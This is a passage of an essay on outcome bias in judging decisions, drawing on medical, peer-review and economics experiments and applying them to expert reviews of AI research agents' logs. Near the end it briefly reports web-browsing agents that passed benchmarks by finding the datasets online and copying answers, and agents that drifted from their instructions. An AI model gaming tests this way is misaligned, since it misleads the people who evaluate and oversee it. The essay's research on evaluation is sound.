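The effects look at least twice as large as the original ones, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. In 1988, the same people rated both versions and could keep their answers consistent. The 2023 participants also had to say whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which may have made the outcome more prominent. Still, a reviewer who reads one log with one ending is in a position more like that of the 2023 participants.

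The gap was larger for physicians than for patients in both studies, possibly because participants thought a physician might have known more about the patient's chances than the description revealed. A failed operation would then be some evidence that the physician had missed a warning, so part of the extra gap would be a warranted outcome effect. Participants had less reason to think a patient had such knowledge, but in the 2023 study they still rated the patient's decision 0.86 points lower when the operation failed.

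Aiyer and colleagues added questions that might explain the effect. Participants held the decision maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (averages of 6.01 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale), the opposite of what the researchers expected. They were also more inclined after a success to think that most people would have chosen the operation (4.04 and 3.78 out of 5). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome's effect on ratings of the decision. A reviewer might similarly come to think, after a successful run, that any competent researcher would have tuned the learning rate.

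Ratings varied much more after failures (standard deviation 1.47) than after successes (0.81). Evidently, some participants condemned the decision when the operation failed, while others still approved of it. If experts react to failed runs the same way, knowing the outcome could make them disagree more with each other as well as give lower ratings.

Neither the original experiment nor the replication included people who rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the gap could come from successes raising ratings, failures lowering them, or both. For the same reason, the results don't show whether reviewers who don't see a failed run's outcome would rate its decisions as highly as those of a successful run.

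### Whether the judges wanted outcomes to count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in Experiment 1 whether they should have taken outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still rated successes significantly higher than failures. Four of the eight believed they had ignored outcomes, but all four had given successes higher ratings on average.

Most participants in Experiment 4 also rejected using outcomes to judge decisions, though many admitted afterwards that outcomes had influenced them. Some who defended the practice treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others thought that the outcome mattered most when a life was at stake.

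The 2023 participants, by contrast, mostly thought the outcome should be taken into account. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them about this on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the averages for the four versions were between 4.1 and 4.5. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2. (The paper's discussion describes these 44 as people who considered outcomes important, which contradicts its results.) Even they rated the decision higher on average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though the size of this gap is uncertain with so few people.

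Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. But the answers also suggest that many people find it natural to judge a decision by its result. An expert asked to "evaluate the agent's decisions" from a log may do the same and not consider it a mistake. Clear instructions about what to rate could correct that misunderstanding, but they would help less with the bias that remained in people who already agreed that outcomes should not count.

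### From a short case to a long log

The heart case is a few sentences long, while an agent's log can contain thousands of steps. The extra detail might give a reviewer better grounds for her rating and so weaken outcome bias, as seeing the decision process did in the earlier experiment on bankruptcy predictions. It might also strengthen the bias, because a long log contains more small warnings that seem important only after a failure. None of these experiments varied the amount of detail, so they don't show which effect is larger.

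Logs also seldom include the odds, which Baron and Hershey gave in most of their cases. A reviewer who must estimate the odds can be affected by hindsight bias as well as outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey expected the two together to distort evaluations more than either alone. But she may also have more to learn legitimately from the outcome. The 1.36-point gap for physicians is therefore not an estimate of log reviewers' bias.

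The identical ratings in Experiment 1 suggest that reviewers could compare repeated runs. If two runs made the same choice on the same evidence but ended differently, a reviewer could rate both choices side by side and would have to justify any difference between the ratings. This would not guarantee fair ratings, because participants in Experiment 1 still favored successes overall. It also requires two runs that match until the choice.

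None of these experiments tested experts judging decisions in their own field. A specialist in training small language models could estimate for herself the odds that tuning would help, so she might rely less on the outcome. But once she knows that the tuning failed, she could also be better at explaining why it was bound to fail. Studies of lay people cannot show which tendency is stronger, but researchers have run comparable tests on specialists, including anesthesiologists who reviewed other doctors' cases.

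## Experiments with doctors and scientific reviewers

Doctors review one another's decisions from written case notes, and scientists review one another's manuscripts before publication. Both know the field they are judging, so they might be better than students or online volunteers at telling a poor decision from bad luck. Researchers have tested this by giving experts the same case or manuscript with different outcomes.

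### Anesthesiologists and the severity of an injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and the patient had been injured. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in the injury, replacing a temporary injury with a plausible permanent one or the reverse. Each anesthesiologist read only one version of a case and did not know the purpose of the study. They could rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge. They had no checklist and relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

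The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Ratings were significantly harsher for the more severe injury in 15 of the 21 cases.

Changing the outcome in both directions helps to rule out the possibility that the invented endings seemed odd and made reviewers suspicious of the whole case. Such suspicion would have lowered the ratings in both directions, but ratings rose when the invented injury was temporary.

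The 31 points measure how many verdicts changed, which could overstate how far each reviewer's opinion moved. Reviewers had so few possible answers that a slight change of mind could turn "appropriate" into "less than appropriate" for anyone nearly undecided between the two. Part of the outcome's effect may also be warranted. Permanent brain damage, for example, might suggest that a patient had gone without oxygen for longer than the case summary indicated.

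Every case had a bad outcome, so the study compared severe harm with milder harm and doesn't show how the anesthesiologists would have rated the same care if the patient had been unharmed. The equivalent for research agents would be comparing two failed runs, one that only wasted 20 GPU-hours and one that also overwrote another project's data.

Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarizes a patient safety meeting where Cheney later discussed this work. In a related study, pairs of reviewers independently read the same malpractice claim files. Their agreement about whether the care was appropriate was only slight when the injury was temporary, but fair to good when it was permanent. Cooper notes that they could have agreed more about permanent injuries simply because reviewers were more likely to call the care inappropriate in those cases.

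If several experts condemn a decision in a failed run, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they all know the run failed. A bad outcome doesn't always produce agreement, though. In the 2023 replication of Baron and Hershey's heart case, ratings varied more after failures than after successes.

### The Iowa malpractice survey

A survey of doctors in Iowa found almost no effect of this kind. Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa wanted to know whether courts could learn more from polling ordinary doctors than from hearing a few hired experts. According to Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, they reduced each malpractice case to a one-page summary. In every case, a doctor had missed a diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. They also quoted the expert witnesses on each side, then asked the surveyed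 doctors whether the doctor in the case should have referred the patient for further evaluation.

The team contacted 350 family physicians and 216 specialists in community practice, and 219 of the family physicians and 110 of the specialists replied. In the three cases the courts had already closed, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family physicians would have made a different referral decision from the doctor who was sued.

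The researchers also sent out three variations on two of these cases. Changing the patient's outcome barely altered the percentages, but changing the symptoms altered them substantially. The doctors were apparently responding to what the defendant could have seen at the time.

Relias Media illustrates this with a patient who had unusual symptoms and died of a heart attack, and a young woman who survived a missed appendicitis. Most respondents considered the first doctor's care adequate, while about 80% considered the second doctor's inadequate. The comparison shows that a patient's death doesn't automatically lead doctors to condemn a colleague, but it is weaker evidence than the variations because the two patients differed in symptoms as well as outcomes.

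### Why the two studies might disagree

The Iowa doctors said which referral decision they would have made, while the anesthesiologists judged whether someone else's care was appropriate. A doctor asked about her own practice can draw on habit. If she always refers patients with certain symptoms, she can say so whether or not this patient died. When she judges whether a colleague's care was appropriate, the harm to the patient may make her more inclined to assign blame.

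Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore the outcome when he asked them to, but they were estimating the odds of different outcomes of an obscure war and had no habits to rely on. An expert on training language models may have such habits, so a reviewer of the invented log could start by saying what she would have done after the null test.

However, the answer would not show whether the agent's decision was good. Most of the Iowa doctors assumed that other doctors would make the same referral decision, even when their own choice was unusual. Similarly, a reviewer who would never have used the remaining GPU-hours for tuning might not realize that many competent colleagues would have.

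The cases also differed. Everyone in the Iowa survey knew that the doctor had missed something, whatever happened to the patient. If the error mattered most to them, a more severe outcome would have added little to their criticism. Criticism also had little room to increase, since 88% of respondents already disagreed with the doctor's decision.

The survey's design could also explain part of the difference. Caplan and colleagues compared 21 pairs of cases and found no significant effect in six, whereas the Iowa team had only three variations, some of which changed the symptoms. With so few comparisons, the team could easily have picked cases in which the outcome made little difference. The quotations from both sides' witnesses may also have reminded respondents of arguments they would otherwise have overlooked once they knew the outcome. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced hindsight bias in a similar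 way, by having people consider how a study could have turned out differently.

Neither study had doctors answer both questions about the same cases, so the results can't show which of these explanations is right. The wording of the question is worth testing first because it would be the easiest to change in a log review.

### Doctors who were told nothing about the outcome

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included a comparison that Baron and Hershey's studies lacked, ratings made without knowing the outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, each read four short cases. For each case, a computer randomly determined whether the doctor learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The doctors rated the quality of care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

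The researchers had chosen four cases that ranged from excellent to poor care. The outcome made no significant difference to either answer in the case with excellent care, which concerned a patient with a headache, but it made a large difference in the other three.

| Case and quality of care | Rated adequate after a good outcome | Rated adequate with no outcome given | Rated adequate after a bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome (good / none / bad) |
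|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

In the abdominal pain case, learning that the patient's appendix had perforated cut the share of "adequate" ratings by 40 percentage points, while learning that the patient had recovered raised it by only 4. In the chest pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect. When doctors knew no outcome, 8% considered the care adequate, compared with 24% when they knew the patient had done well. Knowing the outcome can therefore make reviewers too lenient towards poor decisions that turned out well, as well as too harsh on good ones that turned out badly.

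Under Bayes' rule, an unlikely outcome should change a rating more than a likely one. For abdominal pain, the doctors who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a bad one at about 15%, so the lopsided result doesn't mean that doctors were more eager to punish failure than to reward success. When the two groups who were told the outcome are weighted by those odds, an average of about 81% rated the care adequate, close to the 84% among doctors who weren't told.

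Passing this test doesn't show that either shift was the right size. If 84% is treated as the probability that the care was adequate, a bad outcome should lower it to 44% only if that outcome is nearly seven times as likely after inadequate care as after adequate care. This calculation is rough, because the share of doctors who judged the care adequate is not the same as any one doctor's confidence that it was. But all of them had read the same account of the care, and the perforated appendix probably didn't add that much evidence about whether it was adequate.

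The risk estimates are easier to assess because they are already probabilities. The average estimate for the abdominal pain case was 14.9% with no outcome given and 32.4% after a bad outcome. That shift would be justified if a doctor's knowledge of such cases amounted to about four earlier patients. These doctors had an average of 13.7 years of clinical experience, so most had probably seen far more. Even allowing for Hedden's point that people can be unsure how to weigh their evidence, much of the shift looks like hindsight bias.

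The doctors may have avoided outcome bias in the headache case, where the care was excellent, because they all recognized that a bad outcome was rare. Their average estimates of its probability were between 6.6% and 8.0%, whatever they had been told. Plaum and colleagues report that Gupta et al. had found the same pattern in the United States, with no significant effect in the headache case and large effects in the others. Knowing the outcome may therefore do little to bias reviews of clearly good decisions. But reviewers of agents' logs will often be more interested in contested decisions, such as dropping a hypothesis after one small test.

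Plaum and colleagues also report that years of experience did not affect the bias, but their main analysis could not establish this. For that analysis, they list a test of whether more experienced doctors gave higher or lower ratings in general, but no test of whether the outcome influenced those doctors less.

### Outcome bias in comments about the process

In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 supervisors, nearly all of them general practitioners, to assess decisions by residents (doctors in specialist training) in six fictitious cases. Each case had two probable diagnoses. In one case, a resident assumed that a patient who was short of breath had pneumonia and prescribed antibiotics, without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs).

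Both versions of each case contained the same omission and differed only at the end. In one, the patient recovered, and in the other, the patient got worse because the resident had missed the second diagnosis. Each supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands is 6, so the same reasoning received a passing average only when the patient recovered.

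Part of this difference could be warranted. A supervisor who wasn't sure how seriously to take the second diagnosis learned something when it turned out to be correct. But both versions showed that the resident hadn't considered it, so supervisors learned less from the outcome than they would have if the resident's reasoning had been hidden.

The supervisors also wrote comments, which the researchers divided into separate points. On average, supervisors made 2.35 negative points about cases with a bad outcome and 1.80 about cases with a good one. Yet about 97% of the feedback concerned the diagnostic process, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. Someone who read one supervisor's comments would probably have seen a careful review of the resident's reasoning and no sign of outcome bias.

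A review of an agent's log could be misleading in the same way. An expert who knows that the tuning failed might correctly criticize the agent for skipping the calculation. The bias becomes visible only if experts who read the successful version make the same criticism less often. Requiring reviewers to explain their ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect outcome bias.

Writing comments may also be a poor way to reduce the bias. When the supervisors scored the residents again after writing their comments, without referring to their first scores, the scores did not change significantly.

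Experts can also find more mistakes when the outcome is bad. Van Sassen and colleagues cite a study by Zwaan et al. in which doctors reviewed the diagnostic reasoning in ambiguous cases. The doctors identified twice as many errors when the diagnosis had turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was identical.

Knowing the outcome can affect how experts read raw evidence. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest x-rays differently from those who don't. Some evidence in an agent's log is just as open to interpretation. A reviewer who knows the tuning failed may see a plateau in a training curve that she would otherwise have dismissed as noise.

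### The same manuscript with two results

Zwaan's finding has a close parallel in scientific peer review. In a trial published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers a fabricated manuscript without telling them it was fake. Seth Leopold, an orthopedic surgeon on the team, presented the results at a congress, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. The manuscript reported a trial of antibiotics for people having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued on antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards.

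In one version, one treatment worked better, while in the other, neither clearly did. The rest of the text was the same, including five subtle mistakes the researchers had planted. They chose a question that surgeons were still debating, so that either answer would be equally likely to affect patient care. This makes it harder to argue that reviewers preferred the positive version because it was more useful.

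Two orthopedic journals sent the manuscript to 238 reviewers in 2008 and 2009, and 210 returned a review. The reviewers knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but not which one it would be.

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |

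The recommendations are the least informative of these measures for judging decision quality, because a reviewer may prefer to publish a positive result for reasons unrelated to how well the researchers worked. Science News reports that the effect also differed between the journals. At one, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% recommended publishing the other. At the second, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

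The scores for the methods section are more relevant. Leopold argued that even a reviewer who found the null result too dull to publish had no reason to mark down the methods. A null result can be evidence of a weak method, such as a sample too small to reveal a real difference, but the reviewers could check for this by reading the whole methods section. They should have learned little more from the result, especially since surgeons considered either answer plausible.

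Reviewers of the null version found about twice as many of the planted errors as reviewers of the positive version, so they weren't simply inventing faults, and by this measure their reviews were more accurate. Even so, they found fewer than one of the five errors on average. The positive result may have reassured reviewers that the study was sound, or the null result may have prompted them to look for what had gone wrong.

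If experts find more flaws in the logs of failed runs, the agents may have worked less carefully in those runs, or the experts may have searched the successful runs less thoroughly. Distinguishing between these explanations would require planted errors or some other independent count of flaws.

The preference for positive results may be smaller elsewhere. In a field experiment, *Metascience on Peer Review*, Elson, Huff and Utz varied the statistical significance of a study's main result. According to the magazine Discover, reviewers favored significant results, but this was "not a huge effect".

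### Economists and null results

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, asked 480 economists to assess short descriptions of invented studies, each covering the question, method and main result. One description concerned 1,188 high school graduates from disadvantaged backgrounds, half of whom received $8,000 towards their studies. The money raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points in one version and by 1.1 points in the other, which was too little to be statistically significant.

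The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new samples, was 2.9 points in both versions. The data were therefore compatible with a true effect of roughly 1 to 12 points in the first version and −5 to 7 points in the second. The second version did not show that the money was useless, just as the invented agent's small test did not show that sorting texts "has no effect".

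The economists thought studies with null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published. They also rated these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality and 0.33 lower in importance. The effect was similar among doctoral students, journal editors and specialists in econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, so more training in statistics evidently didn't remove it.

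The publication figure is the economists' prediction of what a journal would do, so it doesn't measure their own bias. An economist who correctly believes that journals dislike null results should give a lower number for them. The quality ratings are closer to a log reviewer's judgments because they express the economists' own opinion of the study.

A rational reader might still rate a null study lower. If she expected a real effect and couldn't observe everything about how the researchers worked, a null result would be some evidence that they worked badly. Chopra and colleagues tested this explanation by adding other experts' forecasts to some descriptions. If experts had predicted no effect, a null result should no longer suggest poor work and the penalty should shrink, but it didn't shrink significantly. When experts had predicted a large effect, the penalty on the chance of publication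 grew by 6.3 points, but the penalty on quality did not change significantly.

These results are evidence against the rational explanation, but they don't rule it out, because the estimates of how the forecasts affected quality ratings were imprecise. For forecasts of a large effect, the estimates were compatible with a penalty anywhere from 0.41 standard deviations larger to 0.24 standard deviations smaller.

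In a second experiment, the researchers asked 95 graduate students and early-career economists to rate how precisely each study had estimated its main result. Participants rated null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the standard errors were the same. Chopra and colleagues conclude that at least part of the penalty for null results may be a bias, because people who already know a study's precision cannot learn more about it from the result.

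More charitably, some participants may have judged precision relative to the size of the effect. An error of 2.9 points is large compared with an effect of 1.1 but modest compared with one of 6.6. The study also gave some participants a p-value instead of the standard error, which they would have had to work out themselves. A p-value is the probability, if there were no real effect, of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed.

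In the main experiment, presenting results with p-values lowered the quality ratings of null studies by a further 0.34 standard deviations. This suggests that the penalty depends partly on how a result is reported. A log that ends with "no significant improvement" might lead to harsher ratings than one that gives the measured change in training time and its margin of error.

Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, which limits how far these findings apply. Participants saw a summary instead of a full paper, so they had more reason than an expert with a complete log to use the result as a clue to the quality of the rest of the work.

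### The closest match to an agent's log

The experiment by van Sassen and colleagues is the closest to an expert's review of a decision in an agent's log. The supervisors rated another person's choice and could see what that person had known and failed to check. The cases were ambiguous, as many research decisions are, and ended in either success or failure, whereas every patient in the study by Caplan and colleagues was injured. The experiment by Plaum and colleagues is almost as close, and it is more useful for estimating how masking outcomes might change ratings because one group was not told the outcomes.

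The doctors were reacting to harm, which is the main difference from log reviews. Nobody gets hurt when an agent's learning-rate tuning fails, so an expert may feel less need to blame the agent than a supervisor feels after a missed embolism. The one-point gap in the supervisors' scores could therefore overestimate the gap in log reviews. The manuscript trial suggests that some gap would remain, because reviewers scored identical methods lower when the result was null, even though the null result hurt nobody.

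That trial is also the better guide to how experts search a long document for mistakes. The medical cases were short enough for a reader to consider every detail, but it is easier to overlook an error in a manuscript, and easier still in a log of several thousand steps. However, the reviewers judged a finished study as a whole, without seeing the choices that led to it or the options the researchers rejected. The economists in Chopra and colleagues' experiment had even less information, so their experiment is the weakest guide to log reviews. In one respect, though, it comes closest to the subject of the invented log, because it shows how readily trained researchers treat an inconclusive result as a sign of inferior work.

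## How reviewers of research agents' logs have handled known outcomes

Kirgis and colleagues had two research agents work on open questions in machine learning, and experts rejected both papers the agents wrote. The team then read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. They already knew the outcome, like a reviewer who opens the invented log knowing that the tuning failed.

### Two rejected papers

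The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. In the Personas project, the question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In the TabPFN project, the task was to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

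Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). David Africa gave the Personas agent's paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN agent's paper a 1.

The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. Nguyen mainly objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The invented agent made the same mistake about sorted texts. This criticism doesn't depend on the outcome, because the inference would be just as weak in a paper that a conference had accepted.

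Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded uncreatively to problems in their research design, did not backtrack effectively from dead ends, managed their time and budgets badly, and drifted from their instructions.

### Who read the logs, and what they knew

Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz led the log analysis, with contributions from seven others and some help from AI tools. The paper credits Africa and Nguyen with reviewing the agents' papers, not with reading the logs. So most of the people who judged the agents' decisions were not the specialists who judged the results. Stephan Rabanser, an author of the original TabPFN paper, connected the two groups, since he reviewed the agents' papers and belonged to the core team that interpreted the findings.

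The paper doesn't date the log reading, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team, places it after the rejections. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs "to better understand these results". The readers almost certainly knew the verdicts, and neither the paper nor the essay mentions any attempt to hide them.

Other researchers have also read logs to explain a known outcome. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), the researchers gave a model the outcome of each coding run and instructed it to explain why the run ended that way. This is a sensible way to find possible causes, but it doesn't involve checking whether the same decisions would have looked reasonable after a success.

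Readers of the logs would soon have found repeated rejections even if Africa's and Nguyen's scores had been hidden from them. Each agent repeatedly submitted its draft to a subagent, a second AI system that saw only the paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. In about fifteen rounds across the two projects, this reviewer never recommended acceptance.

The original authors had a different kind of extra knowledge, because they had already answered the questions by their own methods. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. He knew that another approach had produced a paper he thought worthwhile, which may have made the agent's approach look worse. He was a little like the participants in Baron and Hershey's gambling cases who learned what the rejected option would have paid.

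Some criticism of the agents' decisions predates the rejections, however. Before the main experiment, Kirgis and colleagues ran two pilots on the same questions, with the model's reasoning switched off, and read the logs by hand. They noticed that the agents explored too little and committed to an approach too quickly. They never sent the pilot papers to the original authors, because they didn't think them good enough.

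The complaint about early commitment therefore cannot have started with Africa's and Nguyen's verdicts. But the people who made it already had a low opinion of the pilot papers, so they made it with some knowledge of the outcome. The complaint also gave the team a reason to look for early commitment in the main logs.

### Stopping after five hours

The clearest example of early commitment comes from the Personas project. The agent planned to spend 36–48 hours evaluating three methods. It quickly tested the first, saw some basic positive results, disregarded the other two and ended its exploration after five hours.

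Someone who read only the log of those five hours would have good reasons to call the decision premature. The agent had 115 hours left before its original deadline and had spent little of its budget, so it could easily have tested the other methods. It had no evidence against either of them. Its plan shows that it had considered them worth testing, and nothing it learned about the first method gave it a strong reason to change its mind.

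The agent's conduct in those five hours can also be defended. Positive results are a reason to pursue a method, and researchers often abandon a plan when an early test goes well. After the pilots, the team had barred the agents from starting to write before hour 48, but let a subagent lift this restriction if it judged the exploration sufficient. In the Personas run, the subagent approved the exploration at the first attempt. Kirgis and colleagues count the short exploration as a failure both of judgment and to follow instructions, but the agent arguably kept to the rules because it had this approval. A reviewer might reasonably blame the subagent, or the people who gave it the power to lift the restriction.

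The log up to hour five can thus support the verdict "too early", though a competent reviewer could disagree. The team also wrote that the agents had committed to "unpromising approaches", but the log doesn't support this for the Personas agent, whose only results at hour five were encouraging. Later, a null result led the agent to drop its planned headline finding, and a comparison with a rival method then overturned the replacement claim. Calling the approach unpromising at the time the agent chose it relies on these later results.

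The rejection also affects how much the decision seems to matter. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the poor results to their five failure modes, but Africa's review does not mention the length of the exploration. He objected that the five personality traits were hand-picked and the datasets small. He also criticized the agent for training models on text typical of a trait and then measuring the trait by counting typical words. More exploration might have prevented some of these problems, but nobody ran the other two methods, so we don't know whether they would have led to a better paper.

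Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far the rejection should have moved a reader's opinion. Suppose someone who has read the first five hours sees a 30% chance that stopping was a sound decision, and that the paper had a 40% chance of acceptance if it was sound and a 25% chance if it wasn't. With these invented figures, the overall chance of acceptance is about 30%, which matches the median forecast the team's collaborators made before the experiment. After the rejection, the reader should lower her estimate that stopping was sound from 30% to about 26%. If she lowered it to 10%, most of the change would be outcome bias.

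The rejection justifies only a small change in how log readers judge the agent's decision to stop, because it was likely whether or not that decision was right. The change could be larger for readers who were not specialists in the subject, since they could learn from the reasons in Africa's comments, though not from the score of 2, which parts of the agent's work an expert considered weak.

### Five runs without a success

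To judge whether early commitment causes failure, readers need to know how often it occurs in successful projects. Kirgis and colleagues had none to examine, because their two pilots, their two main runs and a repeat of the TabPFN project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, all produced poor papers. If researchers who write excellent papers also tend to settle on a method within hours, the Personas agent's quick decision would not explain its paper's rejection.

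The team recognized this problem in another part of the study. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers that kept rejecting the agents' drafts could distinguish good research from bad, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The same argument applies to the five failure modes, since a behavior that appears in every failed run may be a cause of failure or just something that agents always do.

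The few comparisons the study allows don't settle whether longer exploration helps. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day, far longer than the Personas agent, and received the lower score. The two projects had different questions and graders, so this is hardly evidence that exploration does harm, but the scores also provide no evidence that it helped.

The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily a known failure can make opposite choices look wrong. The two main agents committed early and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly tried different hypotheses and began to scale up a solution only after using most of its budget. It ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues treat both as poor resource management.

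Both criticisms may be right, because an agent can explore too little or too much. But a reader who knows a project failed can fault almost any split of time between exploring and building. To guard against this, reviewers could state before reading a log how much exploration they expect, given the question and the budget. They would then have to hold an agent that stopped at hour five to the same standard as one that continued until its money ran out.

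Outside open-ended research, readers can make some of the missing comparisons between process and outcome. In *AgentLens* (2026), an automated audit of coding runs, 54.9% of failing runs stayed fairly close to processes known to work, while some passing runs followed poor ones. These comparisons are easier for coding tasks because researchers can repeat the tasks with few resources and grade the results by running tests.

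### Forecasts made before the results

The team took a precaution that is rare in reviews of this kind. Before sharing any results, they asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. The respondents knew how the team had set up the agents but received neither research question with the survey. (Two of them, including Africa, had helped to set up the Personas project.)

| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
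|---|---|---|
| A weak accept or better from the original authors | Median probability 30% | Both papers rejected |
| A novel and defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer, even without an acceptable paper | Median probability 60% | Some minor findings of interest, but no substantive answer |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take | 10 of 12 said yes, 2 said it depends | Underpowered tests and early rejection of hypotheses |
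| A loop of errors that the agent cannot resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | The agents resolved all but one technical problem, a software bug that the team fixed |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found none |

These forecasts protect against hindsight bias about the project as a whole. Five of the twelve had put the chance of a weak accept or better at 40% or more, including one who put it at 95%, so the team can't claim after two rejections that everyone had known the agents would fail. It also can't claim to have expected the agents' success at engineering, because nearly everyone who answered that question had predicted the opposite.

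The survey responses offer much less protection for judgments of individual decisions. Nobody asked the respondents how long an agent should explore three candidate methods or showed them a log cut off at hour five. They are comparable to Fischhoff's students who judged the war without knowing who had won, but only on the question of whether the agents would succeed.

The forecasts can also help show whether readers found only what they expected. Seven of the twelve respondents thought that a lack of creativity or judgment would be the main reason for any failure, and both appear among the five failure modes. This could mean that the forecasts were accurate or that expectations influenced the reading. The team did report the absence of error loops and selective reporting, contrary to most respondents' expectations, so they weren't simply confirming the survey. But an endless loop of errors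 is easy to recognize in a log, while deciding whether an agent lacked creativity takes interpretation, which expectations can influence more easily. The coauthors disagreed about whether to call the problem a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early idea.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk. They write that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations, and that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They held these expectations before the experiment, and they don't discuss whether knowing the verdicts also changed how they judged the agents' decisions.

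They also released the expert reviews, the survey responses and the agents' logs. They withheld only the TabPFN logs and the agent's paper, because the original paper was still unpublished. Outsiders can therefore check the account of the five-hour exploration against the Personas log. Such a check would reveal a factual error but probably not outcome bias, since they would also know about the rejection.

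Another precaution is to fix the grading criteria in advance, which leaves graders less room to adjust their standards to the result. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a scientist specifies the criteria for judging an agent's work on a follow-up to the scientist's own paper. It contrasts this method with that of Kirgis and colleagues, whose experts graded papers that had already been written. The benchmark's criteria apply to the finished research, though, and decisions made along the way would need separate criteria.

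### What pass-or-fail scores had hidden

Several of the same researchers had published a paper in May 2026 making the general case for log analysis. For that paper, Kirgis and colleagues closely read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and compared their findings with reports from organizations that evaluate AI systems.

Reviewers of agent logs have found that a recorded outcome can be wrong. Some web-browsing agents passed because they found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, while a scoring bug in one set of tasks led evaluators to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. A reviewer who lets the score influence her opinion of a decision may therefore be reacting to an outcome that never happened. Even an accurate score can hide important differences, since a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error receives the same mark as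 one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project.

Their main example was τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did relatively badly. They used model judges to search for flawed tasks and then checked each one by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed, for example because a flight's date in the reservation conflicted with the date in the database. Across 13 models, agents completed an average of 20.8% of the tasks in all five attempts. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 40.0%.

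Knowledge of the outcome guided this search from the start. According to the main text, the judges worked without the submission's result, but the instructions in the appendix begin by telling them to check that the benchmark had marked the run as a failure. A judge that follows these instructions looks only for undeserved failures and would miss a task that let agents pass when they should have failed. The search could therefore easily raise the agents' scores but was unlikely to lower them.

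The conclusion is still fairly secure, because a reader can verify the flaws without considering how any run ended. Two conflicting flight dates are a flaw in the task even if an agent passes it. A separate team at Amazon had also examined the benchmark, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Here, outcomes help reviewers decide where to look, but the evidence for each flaw comes from elsewhere. The verdict that an agent stopped exploring too early is harder to separate from the outcome, because no database records how much exploration is enough.

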